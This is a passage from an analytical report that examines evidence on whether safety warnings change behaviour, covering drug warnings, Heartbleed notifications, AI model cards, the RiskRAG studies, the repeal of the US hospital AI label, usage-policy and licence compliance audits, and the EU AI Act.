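That gap corresponds to an r of about 0.13, close to the 0.10 suggested earlier as a starting guess for AI documentation. The effect is impressive in one way, because these operators had already failed to act on headline news about Heartbleed. Unlike the headlines, the emails identified the operators' own servers as vulnerable. Even so, about 60% of those who got an email had not patched by the end of the comparison.

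Many operators who patched their servers did not complete the repair. Attackers might already have stolen a server's encryption keys, so operators also needed to replace its security certificate. Only about one in ten of the sites that were still vulnerable shortly after the disclosure replaced their certificates within a month. Replacing a certificate was a separate job from the routine update and had no visible benefit.

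In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li and colleagues tested which kinds of message work best. They contacted thousands of organisations about less famous problems, such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, and tracked the systems for several weeks. Writing directly to the network's registered contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best and produced a statistically significant improvement over sending nothing. But most recipients took no action, many of the others fixed only some of their systems, and a second message did not help.

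That last result seems to conflict with Dusetzina's finding that repeated warnings work better. The results may differ because a series of drug warnings often brings new evidence and publicity, whereas Li and colleagues sent a reminder about the same problem. An operator who ignored the first email, or never received it, had little reason to respond to another.

### The same list with and without a deadline

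In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began publishing a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. It ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw on the list by a set date, normally within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. Companies and local governments can read the same catalogue, but the order doesn't bind them, so for them it is only advice.

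Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' systems from the outside, found in a 2024 analysis that organisations typically took about six months to fix a flaw on the list and more than a year and a half to fix one that was not on it. Federal agencies met the deadlines more often than other organisations did, but most fixes across all organisations came late.

Neither comparison is an experiment. Flaws get onto the list because criminals are exploiting them, so they would attract attention anyway. Federal agencies also differ from private companies in many ways besides being subject to the order. But we would expect these results if a short list helped people decide what to fix first and a deadline added some pressure. The list is useful even to readers who are free to ignore it, because a security team with thousands of known flaws can't fix them all at once.

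### What the successful warnings had in common

| Warning | What it asked | Cost of complying | Who checked | What happened, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone, 2007 | Take heart risks into account | Low, with a similar drug available | Nobody at first; later, the veterans' system removed it from its list | Use fell by about two-thirds and stayed low for at least a year |
| Cisapride, 1998 | Avoid it in certain patients | A check for every patient | The FDA did not check prescriptions | Unsafe use fell by 2 in 100 over the following year |
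| Antidepressants, 2003 to 2007 | Monitor young patients | Extra time with each patient | The FDA did not check monitoring | No evidence of more monitoring, and less care |
| Cryptography library | Replace a weak method | A line or two of code | The library, each time the code ran | 8 of 11 fixed, within one session |
| Heartbleed emails | Update the software | A free update | Researchers, by scanning | 39.5% patched against 26.8%; the update is permanent |
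| Exploited flaws | Fix listed flaws by a date | Staff time for each update | The US government, for federal agencies | Faster fixes, though often late |

No single condition explains these results. The cisapride warning was specific but failed. The Heartbleed fix was free, but most people who got the email didn't install it promptly. Doctors abandoned rosiglitazone even though nobody was inspecting their prescriptions.

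Warnings worked best when people could comply once, by switching to a similar drug or replacing a line of code, and worst when they required judgement or vigilance with every patient. Most of the successful warnings also had outside help, such as news coverage, a deadline or a program that detected the mistake. These conditions are a reasonable guess at what makes warnings work, but the six cases differ in many other ways, and no experiment has varied the conditions one at a time.

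AI documents rarely meet these conditions. Neither Anthropic's passage on prompt injection nor OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives outside developers directions, and neither appears where those developers write code. The recommendations AI documents do make are often for human oversight, which requires the kind of continuing effort that doctors didn't sustain.

Some AI hazards are better suited to a written warning. If a provider reports that one version of a model handles medical questions badly and the next version doesn't, a hospital supplier can switch versions, much as doctors switched to pioglitazone. The supplier would have to retest its product but would not have to keep watching for the problem indefinitely.

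Providers could also send warnings like the Heartbleed emails. When a firm runs an agent through a provider's servers, its requests normally include a list of the tools the agent can use. The provider could check these lists for agents that can both read private mail and send messages, then write directly to the customers running them. It could do this without reading the mail, although some customers would still object to the inspection. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the provider can't see those requests, so it would have to rely on the model card or build a warning into the software that comes with the model.

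## Has any AI warning been shown to change what developers or deployers do?

The evidence that AI documentation changes what people do is weak. Adding model cards may have led more people to download some models, and a more specific risk report led developers to mention more risks when explaining their choice of model. Neither experiment followed people as they built a product, so neither shows whether the documents made products safer. Since January 2025, the US government has required much of the software used in American hospitals to come with something like a model card, which might have produced better evidence. But regulators have decided to drop the requirement after finding no public evidence that anyone used the information.

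### Do better cards attract more users?

Liang and colleagues ran their experiment on Hugging Face in November 2022. They picked 42 of the site's 5,000 most downloaded models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the team randomly chose 92 similar models that also had little or no documentation and left them unchanged.

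The team uploaded the new cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. If downloads of both groups rise by 5% because AI is in the news, the estimated effect of the cards is zero.

| Batch | Models given a new card | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change in the comparison group |
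|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | Not significant |

The cards made no visible difference to downloads in the first batch and apparently a large one in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models during the holiday. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group, and the method subtracts that change. The difference in the second batch may instead have an unrelated cause, such as a popular tutorial recommending a few of the models. With only 16 models, a few such cases could change the result a lot.

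The overall effect depends on how we combine the batches. Downloads rose by about 12% on average if all 42 models count equally, before subtracting any change in the comparison group. The figure is about 3% if more precisely measured batches count for more, as in many meta-analyses.

Even if the 29% figure is reliable, downloads are an odd measure of a warning, because a good warning sometimes reduces them by sending people away. Suppose 100 teams a week download a speech-recognition model, and ten of them want it for hospital work that it does badly. A new card with clear instructions and a warning about hospital use attracts 30 more teams. Downloads rise by 30% if all ten hospital teams ignore the warning, but by only 20% if it persuades them all to look elsewhere.

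Programs that use a model may also download it automatically, which adds to the count even though nobody has looked at the card. The new cards were general documentation that covered more than limitations, so any extra downloads could have come from people who now understood how to run the model.

### What popular models have in common

*Learning From the Best*, a much larger study, found the same link between documentation and popularity, but it did not include an experiment. It collected data on about 2.7 million Hugging Face models in February 2026, then excluded recent models, small models and those with fewer than two likes. Among the remaining 66,909, it compared the 10% with the most downloads with the bottom 80%.

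The typical popular model had a card of 451 words, compared with 234 for the typical less popular model. The two groups overlap a lot. If we picked one model at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length and popularity were unrelated. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to source code and research papers.

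The researchers also trained a program to predict which models were popular, using features such as card length and file size. It scored 0.86 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Card length was the most useful feature, but scrambling the lengths lowered the score by only about 0.035, so the program could do nearly as well with the other features.

None of this shows that a longer card makes a model popular. A company that expects a model to succeed will probably spend more on documenting it, and the owner of a widely used model gets more questions to answer on its card. Liang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on cause and effect, despite its mixed result, because the researchers decided when each model got its card.

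The popularity study also provides little evidence about warnings, because none of the 31 features it measured for each model recorded whether the card discussed risks or limitations. The extra 200 or so words on a popular card might all be installation instructions. Still, neither of the two studies found that models with fuller cards were less popular, which offers some reassurance to providers who worry that thorough documentation will drive users away. Neither study separated the warnings from the rest of the text, though.

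### A better risk report

Researchers can learn whether a warning changes decisions only by observing people make them. Rao and colleagues did this with RiskRAG, their system for writing more specific risk reports.

RiskRAG gives developers a draft instead of a blank template. It takes a model's description and searches for similar models among the 2,672 cards with original risk text, along with 649 reports of real incidents. A language model then turns the results into a list of risks for particular uses of the model, suggests ways to reduce them, and ranks risks higher if they have already caused harm.

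A system like this can easily list too many risks. When Rao and colleagues tested the search step on popular models, it found about three-quarters of the risks listed on the models' own cards, but only about a fifth of the risks it retrieved matched anything on those cards. The researchers checked ten models by hand and judged most of the extra risks relevant. Others repeated each other or belonged to a different model's uses, and a later step is meant to remove those. Readers who find several irrelevant risks may stop reading, just as doctors stop reading drug alerts that are usually wrong.

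In their first experiment with users, Rao and colleagues recruited 50 AI developers online. Each developer imagined using a chatbot to screen job applicants and wrote two emails, each asking a manager to approve a different model. They used a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk text from an ordinary model card for the other, in random order, and rated both documents from 1 to 5.

The developers rated RiskRAG higher than the ordinary card for giving clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 against 3.08) and for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40). They also rated it higher for being easy to understand and relevant to the task, but those differences were not statistically significant. Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG.

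These are opinions about documents. The task also required every developer to ask for approval, so none could act on a serious warning by rejecting the model. A developer who thought no chatbot should screen job applicants would still have had to write the email.

### Thirty-one developers against twenty-nine

The second experiment came closer to a real decision. In it, 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 people who worked in media and related fields chose between two models for a media company. The tasks were describing photographs for a website and producing subtitles for broadcasts. People first chose using a short description of each model. They then read about a real incident, along with risk information about both models, and could change their choice. In the subtitling task, the incident involved speech-recognition software that had invented violent language during pauses.

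Each participant did the exercise twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with the risk sections of ordinary model cards. The researchers deliberately picked models with more detailed risk sections than most, so the comparison is a fair test of RiskRAG's format but a poor guide to how it would compare with the blank or copied risk sections on most cards.

| Outcome | Developers | Designers | Media professionals |
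|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice, RiskRAG against ordinary card | 82% against 76% | 70% against 62% | No more often with RiskRAG |
| Explanation of their choice | Better with RiskRAG | Better with RiskRAG | Better, but not significantly |
| Confidence after reading either document | Fell | No significant change | Fell |
| Preferred RiskRAG | 58% | 63% | 70% |

The difference in the top row, between 82% and 76% of 38 developers, is only two people (31 versus 29), so it is weak evidence that a warning changed what developers did. Rao and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference, but we can work out roughly what one would show. Everyone did the exercise twice, so the test would depend on the people who switched models with one kind of document but not with the other. There must have been at least two of them.

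The case most favourable to RiskRAG is that exactly two people behaved differently in the two exercises, and both switched only when they had RiskRAG. Even if the kind of document made no difference, two people would lean the same way half the time, just as two coin tosses land on the same side half the time. If more than two people behaved differently, the evidence would be weaker still. The experiment therefore gives us almost no reason to think RiskRAG changed more developers' choices than an ordinary card did.

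About three-quarters of developers switched even with ordinary cards. This may be because risk sections are far more persuasive than the rest of the evidence suggests. But everyone had also just read about an alarming incident, and the researchers had asked them to reconsider, which can suggest that the first answer was wrong. A third group that read about the incident but received no risk information would have helped to separate these explanations.

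Switching was also easy because nobody had built anything with the first model, whereas in a company it could mean weeks of retesting. And switching wasn't necessarily an improvement, since the researchers had chosen pairs of models with comparable strengths and risks so that neither would be the right answer. If ten people move from the first model to the second and ten move the other way, 20 people have changed their minds but each model has as many users as before. The number of switches is evidence that people were willing to reconsider, but it doesn't measure whether they chose more safely.

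There is better evidence that RiskRAG affected people's reasoning. Three of the researchers scored each explanation for the number of relevant risks, the number of suitable remedies and how well it weighed risks against benefits. Developers did significantly better on all three with RiskRAG. Designers named more risks and reasoned better, while media professionals showed no significant improvement.

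These results call for caution, partly because the researchers scored the effects of their own system, although their scores agreed closely with one another. They also tested three measures in three groups, which makes flukes more likely. A strict correction for nine tests would leave only the designers' improvement in reasoning statistically significant, but that correction is probably too harsh because the measures overlap and the results mostly point in the same direction. A bigger worry is that people given a longer list of risks and remedies will naturally mention more of them, and a developer can copy a remedy into an explanation without intending to carry it out.

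The developers also became less confident in their ability to choose the right model after reading the risk information. This could be healthy, since people who know little about a model should not be very confident about it. Confidence fell more with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three groups. Rao and colleagues connect the drop with the more careful reasoning in people's comments. If people were deliberating more, we might have expected them to take longer to decide, but there was no significant effect on decision time.

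The developers' preference for RiskRAG was weaker this time, with 22 of 38 (58%) choosing it. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. Some of those who preferred the ordinary card liked its fuller explanations, and others were used to the format. A colour-coded summary may be more helpful to people who don't normally read model cards than to those who do.

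### Warning about the product instead of the model

Participants in the first experiment did not find RiskRAG's reports significantly more relevant to their task than ordinary model cards, even though relevance to particular uses was one of the system's main goals. Rao and colleagues suggest combining RiskRAG with tools such as Farsight, which Wang and colleagues designed for people who write prompts for language models. Farsight suggests possible harms of the application someone is building. RiskRAG focuses on the underlying model, and can distinguish an image generator trained on pornography from one trained on safer pictures.

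Developers need information about both the model and their own deployment. A model card can describe how susceptible a model is to hidden instructions, but it can't cover the combination of permissions that the small firm gives its email assistant. A tool with access to the developer's own prompt or code is more likely to connect the two.

Such a tool can also display its warning while the developer is working, but the permission prompts in coding agents show that good timing isn't enough. Unless the tool can identify which harms are likely, it would list everything that might go wrong with an application, which would be more like a pop-up model card than the cryptography library's warning about a specific mistake.

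### A label inside hospital software

The US government has gone further than these experiments by making a kind of model card compulsory. Many of the certified electronic health records used in American hospitals include predictive tools. One might warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while another might estimate how likely a patient is to be readmitted.

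The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification scheme. It completed a regulation known as HTI-1 in January 2024. From January 2025, the regulation required makers of certified software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list, which included who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was for, its known risks and limits, the data behind it, how well it worked and who would keep checking it. Software makers also had to manage their tools' risks, whether or not anyone read the label.

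The office expected hospitals with better information to choose more accurate tools, and estimated that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. For this estimate, it assumed that hospitals would use the information to switch to tools that caught more cases.

Less than a year later, on 29 December 2025, the office (then called ASTP/ONC) proposed to remove both the label and the risk-management duty. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), was for a rule known as HTI-5. The office had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of the facts, or that the label had led hospitals to drop a poor algorithm or test one on their own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and their staff would find the information valuable.

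The office also gave other reasons, and only some of them concern whether the label worked.

| Reason for removing the requirements | Basis | Does it suggest that the label failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians lack the time or training to use the label during care | Reports from software makers | For readers at the bedside, yes |
| No sign that anyone had used it or that care had improved | No public evidence after less than a year | Only weakly |
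| The expected savings had not appeared | The same lack of evidence | Only weakly |
| Many other companies selling similar tools faced no such requirement | A complaint from software makers | No, but it may have made the label less useful |
| The rules were a burden and slowed innovation | Complaints from software makers | No, this is about cost |
| A presidential order called for fewer barriers to AI | Government policy | No |

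The first reason is based on a letter from the software makers' trade group, whose members had to comply. The group may be right about clinicians, because a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to study how a sepsis alert was validated. But software makers are well placed to count how often people open a page in their products, and the office's discussion of the label includes no such count.

The fourth reason deserved more attention. If only some tools on the market have labels, a hospital can't use the labels to compare them all. A labeled tool may even look worse than an unlabeled one, because its maker had to list its limits and the competitor didn't. That would be a reason to extend the requirement or to remove it. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat all such tools alike.

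The office finalized the new rule in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. The office acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the label and the risk-management duty, effective 28 December 2026. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic counters that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review.

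ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), justifies its changes as a whole on the grounds that they reduce the burden on software makers and give hospitals more choice. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). We can't tell from that figure whether the label was worth its cost, because it covers the entire rule, which removes 14 of the scheme's 60 criteria and revises seven more. The EHR Association (2026), the software makers' trade group, welcomed much of the rule, but its statement doesn't mention the label.

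### Was there no effect, or did nobody look?

A lack of evidence counts against the label only if we would expect to see some by now had the label worked. After less than a year, we probably wouldn't, because hospitals take time to choose software and researchers then need time to collect and publish data.

As an invented example, suppose we start by giving the label a 50% chance of having worked. If a label that worked had a 10% chance of producing public evidence in its first year, and one that failed would produce none, then finding no evidence after that year should lower our estimate to about 47%. If researchers had instead studied the label for five years, giving a label that worked an 80% chance of producing evidence, then finding none should lower our estimate to about 17%.

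Any effect the label had would also have been hard to see unless someone set out to measure it. Researchers could detect the roughly 6% fall in prescriptions after drug warnings because health systems record what doctors prescribe. To detect a similar effect here, someone would have to know which predictive tools each hospital had considered, bought, rejected and switched off. If the label had led hospitals to reject six of every 100 tools they would otherwise have bought, no individual hospital would have noticed the change.

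The claim that there was no evidence of even one person opening the label is also weak evidence that nobody did. It covers only what was public, and hospitals have little reason to announce that an administrator looked at a page of software documentation. It would be surprising if nobody in any American hospital had opened one.

The strongest objection to the office's reasoning is that it focused on the wrong readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, several people who commented on the proposal said the label was mainly for the committees that buy software, approve it and monitor its safety. A committee can read a label once and decide for every doctor in the hospital, just as one careful reviewer at a hosting platform can protect hundreds of teams. The share of clinicians who open the label would then be a poor measure of its effect. When the office first argued for the label, it also cited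 hospitals and their staff deciding whether to adopt a tool, and complaints about reading the label during care do not address that use.

This objection shows only that the label could have worked. Opponents of the new rule had until late February 2026 to submit comments, and a hospital that had rejected a sepsis alert because of its label would have been an excellent example for them. Nonalgorithmic, which criticises the removal, gives no such example. The lack of one is also weak evidence, since a hospital might not want to criticise a supplier in public, but it makes it a little less likely that the label was having large effects.

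Nonalgorithmic instead cites a different government programme to show the value of checking on AI companies. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the government's records through a lawsuit.

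The example is a good argument for keeping records of how an AI tool performs, but a weaker one for labels. A label can say how well a tool did in its maker's tests and who paid for it, but not that the tool is turning down too many requests in Texas this month. To find that out, somebody has to compare the tool's decisions with those of human reviewers, and a hospital that did this could discover a bad tool even if the tool had no label. Labels and records are still useful together, because a committee can compare what the maker promised with what the tool does.

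The office's evidence is even less relevant to the risk-management duty. Even if nobody reads a label, that isn't a reason to doubt a requirement that software makers find and reduce the risks in their own products. The office defended removing the duty mainly on the grounds of cost, innovation and government policy.

The label may also have affected the companies that write it. A company that has to state how it tested a sepsis alert, and on which patients, may decide to test it properly first. This would improve care even if no hospital opened the label, and a study of the label's readers would not detect it. The office offered no evidence for or against this effect.

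We therefore don't know whether the label worked. The office found no sign of the changes in hospitals' behaviour that its $3 billion estimate assumed, which was a good reason to doubt the estimate but not to conclude that the information had no value to hospitals. It could have asked a sample of hospital committees whether they had used the label, and compared the tools they bought before 2025 with those they bought later.

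After 28 December 2026, developers of certified software will no longer have to provide the 31 facts, but hospitals can still ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the facts in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever a supplier updates its model. Large hospital groups will find this easier than small clinics, which have fewer specialists to read the answers and less power to insist on getting them.

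## Do usage policies, licences and legal duties bind those who build on a model?

Usage policies and licences formally bind those who build on a model, but audits suggest that many of them break the terms or fail to pass them on. Providers publish too little about enforcement to show how many customers comply. The law could make written instructions matter more, even to engineers who never read them, but the main European duty to follow a provider's instructions doesn't apply until December 2027.

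Unlike a hazard warning, which leaves the decision to the reader, a usage policy forbids certain uses. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Developers who expect to be caught therefore have a reason to comply even if they don't believe in the danger.

### What two providers ask of a legal or medical product

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both allow customers to build products that give legal or medical advice, as long as a qualified human takes part.

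| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence | Advice on a person's own legal position, legal documents for them to sign or file, diagnosis, and treatment |
| Who must take part | A licensed professional | Someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one |
| What that person must do | Have "appropriate involvement"; a human must also review high-stakes legal and medical actions | Review the advice before it reaches the client or patient, with authority to change it, and remain responsible for it |
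| What the client or patient must know | No rule on disclosing AI use, but nobody may imply that the AI has professional credentials | That AI helped to produce the advice |
| Penalties | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right of appeal | A warning, reduced access, suspension or termination |

Anthropic's version is easier to build into a product. A developer can hold each draft until a lawyer approves it and add a line saying that AI helped to write it. "Appropriate involvement" could mean that a lawyer reviews every draft, or only that a lawyer once checked the templates. Anthropic also lists uses the rule doesn't cover, such as explaining what a law says in general, internal research, and helping patients understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given them.

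Suppose the law practice's email assistant drafts a message telling a tenant that she can break her lease. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to read it before it goes out. The policy doesn't require anyone to read a message that arranges a meeting, although an attacker's hidden instructions could do just as much damage there. It therefore requires the approval step that would limit prompt injection, but only for some emails and for a different reason.

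The policy also reaches further down the supply chain than a system card usually does. It applies to developers, customers who get Claude through another company's cloud service, and end users of products built on Claude. The law practice is therefore subject to the policy even if the practice has never seen it.

OpenAI used to check many products before they launched. According to its usage policy's changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in late October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications about two weeks later. OpenAI said it would instead look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. It still requires prior approval in a few cases, such as national security work and services that give other people direct access to its models. For most products, compliance now depends on the customer's own care and on whether OpenAI detects violations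 after launch.

### Searching the GPT Store for "girlfriend"

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether custom GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store followed the company's rules. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with written instructions, documents and connections to other services. OpenAI reviews each one before publication.

The researchers searched the store for 15 keywords, including "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and tested 782 of the chatbots they found. GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each chatbot, based on the chatbot's description, and then judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed version of OpenAI's policy. A chatbot failed if even one of its answers violated that version.

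On this test, 459 chatbots (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These figures don't apply to the store as a whole, because the researchers chose keywords likely to turn up problems.

The strict pass mark also magnifies any mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with a human on 39 of 40 test answers. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, about 12% of chatbots that gave five acceptable answers would still fail. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of cybersecurity answers, since only 7.4% of cybersecurity chatbots failed, but some of those failures may be the judge's mistakes.

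A bigger problem is working out whether a failure came from the builder's customisation or from the underlying model. The researchers put 688 of the sets of requests to GPT-4 without customisation. It failed on 362 of them (53%), while the custom chatbots had failed on 382 (56%). Most failures are therefore weak evidence about whether builders respected the policy. For example, a homework chatbot that writes a whole essay on request is doing what ChatGPT would have done anyway.

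But some builders clearly ignored the policy. At the time, OpenAI banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, yet a search for "girlfriend" returned many of them. Several adopted explicitly romantic personas or linked to similar chatbots on other sites, which the ordinary models did not do. These chatbots had also passed OpenAI's review.

The researchers sent their evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later and asked them to report each chatbot separately on a public form. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the reported chatbots were gone. Cost is unlikely to explain such a small response, because writing the requests and judging the answers cost about $10 for all 782 chatbots, although a company would also need staff to check the results and hear appeals.

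Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their audit broke OpenAI's terms. They had no official way to test custom GPTs in bulk, so they automated their use of the website and argued that the public benefit justified it. OpenAI's current policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so another team would probably need OpenAI's permission to repeat this audit of OpenAI's own enforcement.

An earlier audit, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, which connect GPTs to outside services. Several Actions collected sensitive information such as passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. A language model compared each Action's data collection with its privacy policy, and only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. The base model can't have caused these failures, because a person decided what each Action would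 collect and what its privacy policy would disclose.

### Licences that disappear on the way down

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can inspect requests and close accounts. It can do neither once it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run the model on their own computer. The provider then has to rely on a licence, which permits use of the model on certain conditions. Some AI licences forbid particular uses, such as military ones, and require developers to apply the same terms to whatever they build with the model.

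Few projects seem to keep the licence terms of the models they build on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 9,112 Hugging Face models that had more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 136,375 projects whose code ran one of these models. They then used a program to compare each model's licence with the licences in the project's files.

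The program found a conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. When the model had an AI-specific licence, the project also had one in only 0.4% of links. In nearly all the others, the project had a more permissive licence, which usually requires little more than crediting the original author.

The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how strictly we read the AI licences. Of the 128,568 conflicts, 109,214 involved a model with an AI-specific licence and a project with a permissive one. If we don't count these as conflicts, the rate falls to 5.3%. It is 3.2% if we use a European Commission compatibility table designed for ordinary software.

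Some of these conflicts may not be breaches. A project's code might just name a model, which each user then downloads from Hugging Face with the original licence attached. Whether the project must also repeat the terms depends on the wording of the licence, and lawyers could disagree about it. Jewitt and colleagues describe compatibility as a matter of interpretation and note that their program can't correct mislabelled licences.

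The study also didn't look for misuse. A project can drop a ban on military use without any connection to the military. The program could suggest licences that would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts, which points to carelessness or ignorance more than to intent to break the rules. But the next developer to copy the project will see a licence that permits almost anything, and may never learn about the model's restrictions.

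Developers somewhat more often keep the terms of copyleft licences, an older kind of restriction that requires people who adapt a work to share the result on similar terms. In about 25% of links between a copyleft model and a project, the project was also copyleft. Programmers have used copyleft for decades, and that familiarity may help to explain the gap between 25% and 0.4%, though developers still dropped the condition in about three-quarters of cases.

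### Fifteen million downloads

Downloadable models can still be controlled to some extent, because many people get them from a few websites that can remove them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study for the Oxford Internet Institute, looked at two of these sites for deepfake models, which are image generators adapted to depict an identifiable person. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

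Researchers counted the models tagged "Celebrity" by their creators on Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The researchers relied on tags, names and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no images. The count therefore depends on honest tagging, and the download total doesn't measure how many images people made or show what was in them.

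The study's summary describes these 34,439 models as violating the sites' terms, but its closer reading of Civitai's policy found a loophole, so the total is not a count of broken rules. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of real people on the site, but did not explicitly prohibit models that could produce them. A creator could comply by advertising such a model with modest pictures. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", so many creators seem to have followed the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

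Hugging Face had a stricter rule than Civitai against content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Researchers examined 15,349 versions of two popular image generators by hand. On Hugging Face, 197 of 5,158 (3.8%) were deepfake models, compared with 1,884 of 10,191 (18.5%) on Civitai. The stricter rule may explain some of the difference, but the two sites also attract different people, and the researchers selected models from them in different ways. The 197 are the clearest breaches in the study, because none of their model cards mentioned consent.

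Civitai was more successful with a rule that it actively enforced. It banned photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Enforcement can therefore keep some models off a host's own site, though such models may still be common elsewhere, since the people who make them probably share them in private.

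A host could also target the most active uploaders, since one user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models. But a ban can't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

### What a provider can see

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy reports how many customers have lost access or which rules they broke. Anthropic publishes totals of banned accounts elsewhere, and both companies describe some of the criminals and propagandists they have caught. These figures and cases are evidence that the companies enforce their policies, but they don't show what share of customers comply. If bans double from one year to the next, the cause may be more violations, more customers or better detection.

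Some rules are hard to enforce even when the model runs on the provider's own servers. Anthropic can detect that Claude has written advice about a tenant's lease, but it can't normally see whether a lawyer read the advice before the law practice sent it, because that happens in someone else's software. Monitoring works much better for a request to write malware, because the violation is in the text itself.

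The provider therefore depends on its customers to meet requirements like human review. Anthropic's guidance for people launching products, *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, describes safety as a shared responsibility and the company's own features as "not failsafe", and calls committed partners a second line of defence. A provider could check whether customers comply by auditing a random sample of their products and publishing the share that had the required review.

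### When instructions become a legal duty

The EU's AI Act will turn some instructions into legal obligations. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while the law practice's email assistant probably isn't.

The European Commission's *Article 13* explains that providers of high-risk systems must supply clear instructions for use. These must cover foreseeable misuse that could threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights, as well as normal operation, according to the clause reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*.

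The deployer then has to follow the instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- take technical and organisational measures to use the system as instructed
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if following the instructions may itself create a serious risk
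- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them

US regulators also asked doctors to monitor young people who were prescribed antidepressants, but there is no sign that the doctors complied. Companies are more likely to comply with the European duty, because inspectors can check their logs and whether they have assigned staff. But a company can keep perfect logs and appoint a supervisor who pays little attention.

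Nobody can measure compliance with the EU AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems, because those duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

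A firm that builds a hiring tool on Claude will normally be the tool's provider under the Act and will have to write its instructions for use. The Act doesn't make Claude's system card serve as those instructions. But the firm can hardly describe the tool's risks without knowing the model's, so it will have a legal reason to read the card, and that duty might lead more firms to read it than a better summary would.

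*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, explains that the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, alongside filters and training the model to refuse. But the safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a provider whose model kept producing them would struggle to defend itself by citing its usage policy.

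### Suing over a missing warning

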